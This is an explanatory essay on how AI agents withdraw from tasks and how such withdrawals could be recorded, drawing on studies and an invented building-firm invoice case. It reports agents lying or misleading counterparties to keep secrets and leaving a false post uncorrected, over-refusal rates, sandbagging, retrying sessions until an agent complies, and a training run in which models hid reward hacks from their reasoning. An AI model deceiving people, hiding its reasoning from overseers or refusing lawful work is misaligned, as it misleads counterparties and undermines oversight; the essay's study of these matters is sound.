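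Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, rarely registered the notice. Without a notice, agents finished the job in 98 of 100 trials, so the notice caused the withdrawals. In a smaller test, one of three agents usually carried on when given a claim that the owner had authorised the work, while the other two still withdrew. If an agent stays, the server's owner can't tell whether it missed the notice, ignored it or believed it had permission.

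The owner can also misread an agent that complied. In four trials with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the server returned the notice and the disk figures together, so each agent had run a command before it saw the notice. All four then reported the notice and declined to continue. An owner who only counted commands would have concluded that the agents had ignored the notice.

Munirathinam also tested a milder notice that asked agents to acknowledge a warning and continue. In 100 trials, no agent passed the notice on to its principal. A principal may therefore hear about a counterparty's objection only if the agent treats it as a reason to stop.

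Agents were less likely to stop once they had started work. None of the 40 trials with the two OpenAI models ended early when a halt notice arrived during a server check. The agents always mentioned the notice if it came as a message in the conversation, but only after finishing the job, and they never mentioned it if it came in the output of a command. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the notice came in command output.

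In a separate test, a program that ended the agent's run as soon as the notice appeared worked all 120 times. Such a program makes stopping reliable, but a counterparty that sees only that the activity ended can't tell whether the agent chose to withdraw or a program cut it off.

These were small samples of mostly older models, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between models.

### When the reason is confidential

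An agent may know why it is declining but be unable to explain without breaking a confidence. *TRILEMMA* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) created this conflict in a simulated company where agents assigned employees to two projects. Alice and Carol had each privately told colleagues that they wouldn't work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to join his project. Their agents had instructions not to reveal private information, while another employee's agent kept asking for concrete reasons. An agent could be honest, keep the secret or get its employee the other project, but it couldn't do all three.

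The main analysis covered 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob:

- 41 made false claims, for example about how well the other project suited their employee;
- 66 made only true statements, but used them to suggest a false reason;
- 28 did neither, and most of these simply declined to explain.

Some agents disclosed the secret, and 41 of the 135 revealed that the problem was Bob or the pairing. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both projects properly staffed.

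Two of the 140 agents sent no message at all. A run with a stricter confidentiality instruction shows one reason an agent might do this. In its written reasoning, the agent considered the possible explanations and found each one either false or forbidden. It concluded that pointedly declining to give a reason would also expose the secret, since everyone would guess that the obstacle was a person and Bob was the only candidate. The agent marked Alice as having skipped the assignment, sent her colleagues nothing, and then told Alice what it had done. This is a single documented case, so it doesn't show how often silence has this cause.

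The agent may have overestimated the risk. In the main experiment, Bob's own agent explicitly considered that someone might be avoiding him in only eight of the 38 runs without a clear disclosure, and it dismissed the idea in six of those eight. It considered this in 29 of the 32 runs with a disclosure. But many of the agents that kept the secret also offered a cover story, so these figures don't show how much a refusal alone would have revealed.

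An excuse can be factually true and still misleading. In another experiment, a colleague asked to meet Alice at 4 p.m., the only time Bob could hold his project's first meeting. Alice's agent cited the clash as a reason to avoid Bob's project in 28 of 70 runs. When Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent declined the colleague's meeting or tried to move it in 58 of 62 runs. Bob could have checked the calendar, found a real appointment and still been misled about why Alice declined.

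Confidentiality instructions made agents more likely to keep the secret, but also more likely to mislead someone. Without such an instruction, 71% of agents disclosed the secret and 38% misled nobody. With the strictest instruction, only 1% disclosed it and 21% misled nobody. Telling agents never to lie made little difference.

Principals sometimes got a more accurate account than counterparties. One agent falsely posted that Alice had never done a certain kind of software rollout. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the error, but it left the post uncorrected because a correction might have put her back with Bob. It admitted this only to Alice. The company in the simulation was invented, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the same rates would hold elsewhere.

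### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) publicly states how the company wants its Claude models to behave. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its policy on declining tasks. Claude should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, instead of passing off weaker work as its best. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation".

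This policy rules out sandbagging and the silent stops that were common in some models. It resembles the SEC's rule that a company must report an auditor's departure but needn't give the reason. Unlike that rule, it requires disclosure only "within the conversation", so an agent that tells the building firm it won't pay has followed the policy even if the supplier never hears about it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a similar public document that combines fixed rules with default behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. Users and developers can change some of the defaults, so a counterparty that has read the whole document still can't tell whether a refusal follows one of OpenAI's rules or the deploying company's setting.

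Models also don't always follow the document. In tests by OpenAI, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover every kind of behaviour in the document, from safety to tone, so they don't measure how often a model that declines a task does so openly.

### Refusal codes

Developers usually connect their software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which returns the model's output along with codes that the software can read. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three ways in which Claude's API can turn down a request:

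1. A classifier, a separate program that screens for prohibited content, stops the response. The API returns the stop reason "refusal".
2. The request fails an input or copyright check, and the API returns an error code.
3. Claude itself declines. The refusal arrives as ordinary text.

The third case, a refusal written as text, is closest to a withdrawal because the model has decided not to continue, but it is the only one without a code. If the payment agent refuses to assist a fraud, the firm's software receives the refusal in the same form as any other answer. A person or another program has to read the text to recognize it.

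Classifier refusals are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the code comes with a short explanation and one of five categories: computer attacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Both fields are empty if no category fits. The category is only a rough guide to the reason for a refusal. The competing-models category enforces a commercial restriction, and Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger several of the categories.

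All of this goes to the software that made the request. With Anthropic's tools for building agents, that software can tell whether an agent refused or reached its step limit. But the API returns a classifier refusal as a successful response, so a company that monitors only for errors will miss it.

Some outside testers can see the details too. Inspect, a program from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the structured explanation when a model refuses a test request, though it changes the stop reason to "content_filter". This helps an institute running its own tests, but doesn't let it see refusals at a building firm.

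The end user may also not know that a refusal happened. Developers can set up the API so that when a classifier refuses a request, the request automatically goes to another Claude model, either one that Anthropic recommends or one from a permitted list. The response shows which model answered and marks the handover, but the end user sees this only if the developer's product displays it. For about an hour afterward, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model without a handover marker, though the usage record still shows which model answered.

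When one model's safeguards block a request and a second model answers it, the switch looks a little like a company replacing an auditor that wouldn't sign off on its accounts. The comparison is only partly fair, because the first refusal may have been a false alarm, and the second model may be less capable and pose less risk. Still, someone who sees only the final answer can't tell that the first model's safeguards had blocked the request.

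### What another company's agent can see

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a partial exception, because its signals can reach a counterparty. It is an open standard that lets one agent give a task to another, including one at a different company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

Suppose a supplier's agent uses A2A to ask the building firm's agent to settle an invoice. The supplier's agent can check the task's state whenever it likes, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address for notifications if the firm's agent supports them. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the possible states, five of which matter most here:

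| State | What it tells the supplier's agent |
|---|---|
| Rejected | The firm's agent has decided not to perform the task |
| Input required | It needs more information before it can continue |
| Failed | The task ended with an error |
| Canceled | The task was called off before it finished |
| Completed | The task finished successfully |

The protocol therefore separates a refusal from a crash or a request for clarification. It also has different states for a task the agent declines and a task somebody cancels, a little like the SEC's distinction between a resignation and a dismissal. But no state means "partly done", and an agent that sandbags can report its work as completed.

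"Rejected" is also a broad label. Google Cloud defines it as covering an agent that "can't or won't proceed". The building firm's agent would show the same state whether it rejected the invoice because it suspected fraud or because it couldn't open the file. Corti, which offers an A2A service, uses "rejected" when a customer has too few credits or has configured something incorrectly. A supplier's agent that treated every rejection as an ethical objection would therefore sometimes mistake a billing problem for one.

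The status can include a time and a message, but the message is optional and the protocol has no field for the agent's reason for stopping. A developer could put the reason in the protocol's space for extra data, but agents at other companies would need to know that it was there and what its terms meant. They can't look for the reason themselves because, as Ghumare explains, A2A is designed to hide the other agent's tools, memory and plans.

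Even this limited signal goes only to whoever gave the agent the task. Most suppliers waiting for a payment have only sent the firm an invoice, so they would receive no task state. A regulator would normally have to ask the firm or the developer for the logs. If the payment agent withdraws because it suspects fraud, the firm may get a full explanation and can then decide what, if anything, to tell everyone else.

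## What should an AI agent's withdrawal record contain, and who should receive it?

Calder Homes is an invented building firm whose purchasing agent matches invoices to orders and pays them. On 8 September 2026 the agent reaches an $18,400 invoice from Northgate Scaffolding. It stops because the signature on the delivery note matches one from July exactly, down to a stray pen mark, and the site diary shows no delivery on the date on the note.

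The agent can't tell what happened. Northgate may have billed for scaffolding it never delivered, perhaps with help from somebody at Calder, or a criminal may have sent the invoice in Northgate's name. A clerk may have attached the wrong file to a valid invoice. The agent needs to leave a record that helps in all of these cases without accusing anyone. Most parts of the auditor regime have some use here, though few transfer unchanged.

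### When is the record due?

The SEC's pre-1975 rule applied only when a company hired a new auditor, and Calder would repeat that mistake if it recorded only who finally handled the invoice. Its software could pass the job to a second agent within seconds, and the log would show an ordinary payment. The record should be due when the first agent stops, whether or not anyone takes over.

An agent's withdrawal record has to name the task it refused, because an agent may refuse one payment and still make others, whereas an auditor who resigns ends the whole relationship. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed scheme for recording how agents respond to the policies of services they use, allows for partial refusals. An agent can accept a policy, reject it or accept it conditionally, and must explain any clause it disputes.

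Calder also shouldn't rely on the agent to volunteer a record, since agents in Liu and colleagues' tests sometimes held back without telling the user. The software that runs the agent can open a record whenever a task ends unfinished, then ask the agent why. Records from outside services won't fill the gap. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls sign a receipt with its own key, so that neither the agent nor its operator can fake the history. But as Figuera acknowledges, an agent that calls no service leaves no receipt. Calder's bank would have nothing to sign because the agent never asked it to pay.

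An agent can have its internal record ready in seconds, before anyone has had time to soften it, so it doesn't need the four business days that a company gets. Versions for outsiders should usually wait until a person has looked at the suspicion, and their deadline should depend on the task. Northgate's invoice is due on 15 September, so notice by the 11th would be early enough, but a supplier about to unload a lorry might need to hear within the hour.

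### What should it state?

The SEC has three fixed terms for an auditor's exit, and an agent's record could use four: "agent withdrew", "overseer cancelled", "safeguard stopped" (a separate program ended the run) and "failed". These would distinguish a judgement by the agent from a crash. But Calder has far more control over its agent than a company has over its auditor. A manager who expects an awkward question can cancel the task immediately, and "overseer cancelled" would then be true but unhelpful.

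The record therefore also needs to cover earlier warnings. Suppose that on 25 August the agent told Calder's purchasing manager that two Northgate delivery notes had the same number, and the manager approved payment without explaining why. If the record covers warnings from the past 90 days, it will include that exchange however the September task ends. An auditor can consult its own files, but an agent may have no memory of August, or another copy of it may have sent the warning. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each running copy, which could also link an agent to any sub-agents it created. Calder could use these identifiers to collect the earlier warnings.

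The SEC's four reportable events suggest how to write a short list of grounds, because each describes what an auditor told the company and none requires it to name a crime. A list for agents might be:

1. Continuing appears to break a law.
2. A document or statement that the task depends on appears false.
3. Continuing appears likely to cause someone serious harm.
4. The instruction appears to come from someone with no right to give it.
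5. Another legal or ethical ground, described in one sentence.

Calder's agent would choose the second. The list could be shorter still, but it probably needs some version of the fifth. Munirathinam's notice for halting agents has six reason codes, including "other". An overseer should check that agents don't choose "other" when a more specific reason applies.

Unlike auditors, agents from different developers don't share professional standards for how much evidence they need, so two of them could use the same code for very different degrees of suspicion. Even so, a fixed set of grounds would make refusals easier to compare. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that an agent might learn to refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman. Calder couldn't detect a similar bias against some of its suppliers from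 a single record, but it might by comparing a thousand.

### Who can add to it, and who takes it over?

For an agent, it makes sense to reverse the order used for auditors, so that the agent writes the first account and the company replies. The reply is a weaker check, though, because Calder writes the agent's instructions and stores its log. An independent account has to come from outside the firm, such as from Northgate or from the haulier, who can confirm whether the scaffolding was delivered.

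A valid digital signature is good evidence that nobody has altered a log's entries, but it doesn't prove that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through a case in which an agent's signed log passes verification but lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

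People should add their replies without overwriting the original. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a system of signed permissions for agents that works this way and lets a principal approve a blocked action afterwards. If Calder's finance controller finds the right delivery note, she can attach it and release the payment, and later readers of the record will see both the suspicion and the answer.

Unlike an auditor briefing its successor, Calder needs nobody's permission to show the record to its own staff and agents. Its software can show the whole record to the next person or agent handling the invoice before they can pay it. Briefing the successor is probably the most valuable audit practice to adopt, because starting a fresh copy of an agent is much cheaper than finding a new auditor. If the next handler is an outside payments company, it should receive the ground for withdrawal and the evidence,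 but not the material about Calder's manager.

### One record in three versions

The second column below is the record as the agent leaves it, and the finance controller receives all of it.

| | Calder's finance controller | A regulator | Northgate's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | W-417, 8 September 2026, 10:14 | The same | The same |
| Agent | Calder's purchasing agent, with model and version | The same | Calder's purchasing agent |
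| Task | Pay Northgate invoice 2207 for $18,400, due 15 September | Pay a supplier's invoice | Pay invoice 2207 |
| Outcome | Agent withdrew before paying | The same | Agent withdrew before paying. Do not expect payment on 15 September |
| Ground | A document the task depends on appears false | The same | Withheld |
| Evidence | Signature identical to one from July; no delivery in site diary | The same | Withheld |
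| Earlier warnings | 25 August: duplicate note number. Purchasing manager approved payment | 25 August: duplicate note number. A manager approved payment | Withheld |
| Not known | Who produced the note; whether the scaffolding arrived | The same | Withheld |
| Next step | Review by 11 September | The same | Send any supporting documents to accounts. A person will reply by 11 September |

The controller's version withholds nothing, because Calder already owns all the information. It goes to her because the purchasing manager, who would normally get the agent's messages, is part of what she has to review. The delivery notes and the agent's full working stay in the log, where she can open them, because a short record is more likely to be read.

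The regulator's version omits the manager's post and the details that would identify Northgate, namely its name and the invoice's number, amount and due date. An official checking whether Calder responds properly to its agents' warnings doesn't need to know who they concern, and an unproven suspicion in a government file could harm an honest business. If the official opens an inquiry, they can use the record number to request the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar limit for the people behind agents, whose identities only authorised parties could see. If another law already requires Calder to report a suspected fraud, that law would determine the contents instead.

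Northgate's agent gets much less. The ground and the evidence would read as an accusation if Northgate is innocent, and would show it which detail to forge better next time if it's guilty. The list of unknowns would reveal the same clues. The agent also doesn't get the August warning, which concerns a Calder employee who may have done nothing wrong. The model and version would be of little use to Northgate but could help an attacker, and Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could use agent identifiers to pick targets. The amount and due date are already on Northgate's invoice.

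The notice marks the gaps as "withheld" because a blank might look like an oversight, and a cover story would mislead, as many agents did in Taraz and colleagues' simulation. The word "withheld" could arouse suspicion, but Calder can reduce this by sending the same notice after every withdrawal, including harmless ones. That is also why the notice requests "any supporting documents" and not proof of delivery. Calder should use the contact details it already holds, not any on the invoice, which an impostor might have sent.

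The record number and the offer of a human reply matter because outsiders often have neither. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack by an agent in 2026 but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that it came from an OpenAI evaluation. The two companies learned the source only when their separate investigations connected.

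### Should Calder tell Northgate anything?

Northgate may be counting on the $18,400 for next week's wages, or may send more scaffolding because it thinks the account is in order. A notice lets the company stop relying on work the agent has abandoned. Northgate is also the party most likely to have the right delivery note, so telling it may be the quickest way to correct a mistake. If someone is sending invoices in its name, it will want to know at once.

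Confidentiality is the most obvious objection. If Calder's managers expect the agent to alert outsiders, they may keep documents from it, including those it needs to spot a forgery. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that participants at the workshop on law-following AI overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a lawyer or trustee owes. Lawyers sometimes take these duties to include obeying the law, so an agent could owe them to Calder and still refuse to pay. Sharing Calder's suspicions with the other side would be harder to reconcile with those duties.

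Some participants also objected to law-following agents in general. They argued that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that treating agents as having legal duties might draw attention away from their developers. Agents that reported every suspicion to outsiders would add to that resentment.

The agent may also be wrong, and Northgate could lose other customers over a false accusation. Chan and colleagues, who favour letting agents file incident reports, accept that spurious reports could overwhelm the system and that attackers could send them to distract regulators. They add that companies may resist reporting because it could damage their reputations, and cite aviation's confidential reporting as one remedy.

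These are mostly objections to giving the reason for a withdrawal. They are much weaker against a notice that the agent has stopped, just as the AICPA's fear of defamation claims was a poor argument against reporting an auditor's exit. Calder should therefore tell Northgate that the agent has withdrawn but not why, unless the reason is a danger that the counterparty can't otherwise discover. If the agent had stopped an order because it found that a batch of scaffold clamps was cracking, Northgate and anyone else using those clamps would need to know why.

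Counterparties might also want assurance before dealing with an agent. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent unless its identifier attests to a minimum score on tests of how well it obeys the law. This might encourage firms to use agents that refuse illegal work, but a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with one company's privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

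### What if the company is the wrongdoer?

An agent that refuses to take part in a fraud achieves little if its record goes only to the people behind the fraud. At Calder, the purchasing manager may have forged the delivery note, or the directors may want the invoice paid anyway. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes roles should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their principals and would be less likely than human accomplices to report them to the police. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) studies agents that companies ask to protect company interests against the law.

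Calder could copy part of Section 10A's sequence, in which a warning goes to management, then the board and only then the SEC. An agent's record could go to the finance controller and then to the directors. Sending it to a regulator is harder to justify for now. A Section 10A report follows an investigation by a licensed firm, and the SEC receives very few. If agents at thousands of companies reported every doubtful invoice, a regulator couldn't read them all. It would be better if companies kept records they can't alter and regulators had the power to demand them.

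Current rules on AI incidents require automatic reports only for much larger harms. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of the most powerful models to tell the state within 72 hours about critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so they will be about as private as Section 10A reports. California and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models that cover incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains.

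Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including deaths, serious harm to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). A separate reporting duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident under this duty is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Withdrawal records would benefit from a similar rule, since Calder will be more willing to keep them if they can't be treated as admissions of wrongdoing.

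All of these duties are triggered by harm, whereas a company must report an auditor's exit even if nothing has gone wrong. An agent that refuses to pay a forged invoice prevents the loss, so a rule based on harm would not cover the refusal. The duties also fall on companies that develop or supply AI systems, but Calder only uses one. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that agents and openly available models urgently need their own independent incident reporting. They note that half of the agents downloaded by early 2026 were for use in unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

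### Will the recipient act on it?

The agent's record is useless if the next agent reads it and pays anyway. The closest evidence comes from search tools, which normally return their best matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when the tool refuses instead. They took 557 questions and, for each one, removed the passages containing the answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The tool then replied that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Nobody had told the agents that it could refuse. The right response was to answer "unknown", and the table shows how often they did so:

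| | Ordinary search results | Results plus a prior instruction not to guess | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | Under 1% |

In the first group, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%, but the effect was uneven even within this group. Haiku gave up on 80% of one set of questions but only 34% of the other. Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory and were right about 39% of the time. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded it for answering "unknown", searched more. In 72% of the cases where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning described findings it had never seen.

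The wording mattered too. In the first group, a bare code raised the rate to 79.5%, only a little less than the explanation did. Adding a suggestion to try another search or answer "unknown" raised it to 92.5%. But when the tool returned the irrelevant passages with a warning that they might be unreliable, the rate was only 29.2%, apparently because the agents used the passages anyway.

Agents might take a legal or ethical objection more seriously than a search tool that finds nothing, or less seriously. Still, the results suggest that Calder should hold the invoice back until the finance controller has finished her review, rather than pass it to the next agent with a warning attached, and that the record should specify what to do next. Calder also shouldn't count on a more capable model to be more careful, since Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the agents on answerable questions but one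 of the least likely to heed a refusal.

The safest course is to take the decision away from the model that reads the record. Calder's payment system can lock invoice 2207 as soon as the record appears and unlock it only when the controller signs. Northgate's developers can set up their system so that a withdrawal notice automatically removes the $18,400 from the cash forecast and alerts a person in accounts.

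## What would make an AI agent's withdrawal believable?

Calder's record shows that the agent stopped before paying Northgate, but the finance controller still has to decide how seriously to take the withdrawal. An agent can meet two of the three conditions for an informative exit. It has usually seen something that outsiders haven't, and a good record can distinguish its withdrawal from a crash. But it fails the condition that leaving must be costly. An agent loses nothing by stopping, whether or not the invoice is sound, while an auditor that resigns gives up fees and may face a lawsuit.

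Outsiders care what a party loses by withdrawing mainly because the prospect of loss discourages needless exits. Nobody can give an audit firm ten thousand sets of accounts, some of them fraudulent, and count how often it resigns, so investors have to judge a resignation partly by what the firm stands to lose. Testers can run a similar experiment on an AI agent. If outsiders know how often a model withdraws from unlawful tasks and how often from lawful ones, they can work out how strongly a withdrawal suggests that a task is unlawful, even though the agent loses nothing by withdrawing.

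### How many withdrawals would be justified?

Suppose that agents running one model handle 1,000,000 tasks, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unlawful. They withdraw from 90% of the unlawful tasks and 1% of the lawful ones. That makes 900 justified withdrawals and 9,990 mistaken ones:

900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

If the agents withdrew from only 0.05% of lawful tasks, there would be about 500 mistaken withdrawals, and 64% of all withdrawals would be justified. The table shows other combinations.

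| Withdraws from unlawful tasks | Withdraws from lawful tasks | Justified | Mistaken | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 74% | 1% | 740 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 74% | 0.05% | 740 | 500 | 60% |
| 90% | 15.7% | 900 | 156,843 | 0.6% |

The 74% comes from tests of models that handle images as well as text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, a 2026 paper, found that proprietary models failed to refuse 26.3% of harmful requests when they could use tools and 22.1% when they couldn't. Open-weight models failed to refuse 47.7% with tools and 40.7% without. A 90% withdrawal rate is therefore generous for these models, but the table shows that whether anyone should believe a withdrawal depends far more on the rate of mistaken withdrawals.

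That rate also varies widely between models. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested seven open-weight models, which refused between 0% and 15.7% of ordinary agent tasks at the start of a session. At 15.7%, an outsider would have to investigate about 175 withdrawals to find one that was justified.

The result depends just as much on how common unlawful tasks are where the agent works. If 1% of tasks were unlawful instead of 0.1%, the agent in the first row would be right in 48% of its withdrawals. A controller at a firm with a history of false invoices should therefore take the same withdrawal more seriously than a controller at a firm that has never had any.

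### Measuring the two rates

A developer could publish both rates for each version of its model, but establishing a very low rate of mistakes takes a lot of testing. If an agent completes *n* lawful tasks without one needless withdrawal, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The test by Liu and colleagues has 263 sound tasks, so even a perfect score couldn't establish a rate below about 1.1%. To establish a rate below 0.05%, testers would need about 6,000 lawful tasks without a mistake.

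Real work shows more directly what share of withdrawals were justified, because somebody at Calder learns after each review whether the agent was right. However, a customer that wanted the payment made has a reason to call the withdrawal mistaken. Reviews of withdrawals also never uncover the unlawful tasks that the agent completed. In the first row of the table, the agent completed 989,110 tasks, of which 100 were unlawful, so somebody checking at random would find about one in every 9,900 tasks checked. Planting known frauds in a test takes much less work as a way to count misses.

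A published rate should specify the model version and how people access it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, another 2026 paper, asked models to give a numerical score to a pseudo-scientific statement about the "genetic integrity" of human groups. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website, but the same version never refused through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later repeat. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 runs. A rate measured on the website could therefore be a poor guide to how an agent built on the API, or on a later version of the model, will behave.

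Developers already publish assessments of each new model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results on its standard safety tests compared with the previous Mythos, so a newer version doesn't always have the better record. Anthropic also acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will still block some harmless work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch. Those blocks need to be counted separately from the agent's withdrawals, since they aren't the agent's decisions.

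Outside testers would make the figures more credible. The evaluation group METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. A similar group could measure withdrawals, preferably with secret tasks that developers can't train their models on.

### Who could pay for mistakes?

The agent has nothing to lose, but its developer has customers, money and a reputation. An auditor loses a fee when it resigns, whereas one needless withdrawal among a million tasks costs the developer almost nothing. The developer's incentives therefore affect the model's overall withdrawal rates rather than each decision. Customers notice when an agent refuses a sound invoice but may never find out that it paid a false one, so the market probably pushes developers towards fewer withdrawals, both warranted and needless. Liability for frauds that an agent helped with would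 push the other way. If that liability were heavy enough, a developer might make its agents stop at the slightest doubt, which would make their withdrawals less believable.

The developer could restore a cost by paying Calder, say, $50 for each withdrawal that an independent reviewer finds mistaken. Over 1,000,000 tasks, this would cost about $500,000 if 1% of tasks ended in a mistaken withdrawal, and $25,000 if 0.05% did. A developer whose model often withdrew by mistake couldn't easily afford to make this offer, so making it would be evidence that the model rarely does. But the developer would also need to pay a similar penalty for missed frauds, because otherwise it could avoid paying anything by supplying a model that never withdraws.

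A log that nobody can alter undetected makes it harder for the principal to lie about a withdrawal. Each entry can contain a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so deleting or editing one breaks the chain. Calder could still rewrite the whole chain unless it sent the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. The outsider could learn nothing about Calder's invoices from the fingerprints alone. The log would show that the agent stopped at 10:14 and what it wrote then, but not whether its suspicion was right.

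### Trying again until an agent agrees

A company that shops for an audit opinion has to find a new firm, teach it the business and announce the change. Calder can start a fresh session of the same agent for a few cents. If each session independently withdraws from an unlawful task with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one of twenty completes it is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Seven tries give a better than even chance that the agent will fail to withdraw at least once. To keep that chance below 5% over twenty tries, the agent would have to withdraw 99.7% of the time.

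Assuming that the decisions are independent probably makes this look worse than it is. *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 study, gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's output varies. The model refused 83% of the time. If its decisions had been independent, it would have made the same decision all 20 times on fewer than 3% of the prompts, but it did so on 68%. Asking again mostly makes a difference on the other 32%.

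In the example, suppose an agent always refuses 68 of 100 unlawful tasks and refuses each of the other 32 about 69% of the time, which again makes 90% overall. After twenty tries at each task, practically all of the 32 would get through, but none of the 68. That is far fewer than 88 out of 100, though still about three times as many as get through on the first try.

A principal who opens a new session for every attempt may also, without meaning to, get a less cautious agent each time. Sun and colleagues gave seven models 400 harmful requests each, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. All seven were safer later in the session. The safest, a version of Google's Gemma 4, acted safely 82.9% of the time at the start and 91.8% after 20 tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 5.7% to 57.8%. Most of the improvement came from seeing ordinary requests, not from the agent's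 own earlier answers.

Passing the withdrawal record to the next session would help, because the second agent would start with the first one's evidence instead of having to spot the copied signature itself. This might not be enough, since the two most capable agents that Chandradevan and colleagues tested mostly carried on after a search tool refused them. Earlier refusals can also make some agents too cautious. After 20 refusals, the models in Sun and colleagues' study refused up to 20.8% of ordinary tasks. One mistaken withdrawal could then lead to several more, which a reader might take for independent confirmation.

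All of this depends on Calder passing the record on. Calder could delete the record, replace the delivery note, split the job into harmless-looking pieces or move to another developer's model. The developer could keep its own count of attempts on similar tasks and show it to each new session, but the count would miss any attempts Calder made through a second account or with an open-weight model on its own computers. Unlike a new auditor, an agent can question its predecessor only if somebody tells it that it had one.

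However, most people who try again after an agent withdraws are not looking for a more compliant one. If only 8% of withdrawals are justified, more than nine in ten of the tasks that principals could retry are lawful. Several attempts at the same payment therefore justify human review, but they are poor evidence of guilt.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The reason an agent gives for withdrawing may reflect the model's habits more than the task. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of how models refuse harmful requests, found that 70% of refusals cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited inability. But Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. A reader who compared one refusal from each might think Claude had found something worse, when each model was refusing in its usual way. Companies'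 boilerplate about auditor changes likewise reveals little about the particular case.

An agent could also present an ordinary failure as an objection, or an objection as an ordinary failure. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether the model cites harm, a lack of the necessary tools, both or neither. The distinction is useful to anyone compiling a model's record, because the study's automated judge could count both "I don't have access to that tool" and an ethical objection as refusals.

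Training can make an agent stop stating its real reasons. In October 2026, Google reported on a small training run, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for "reward hacking" (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related wording fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

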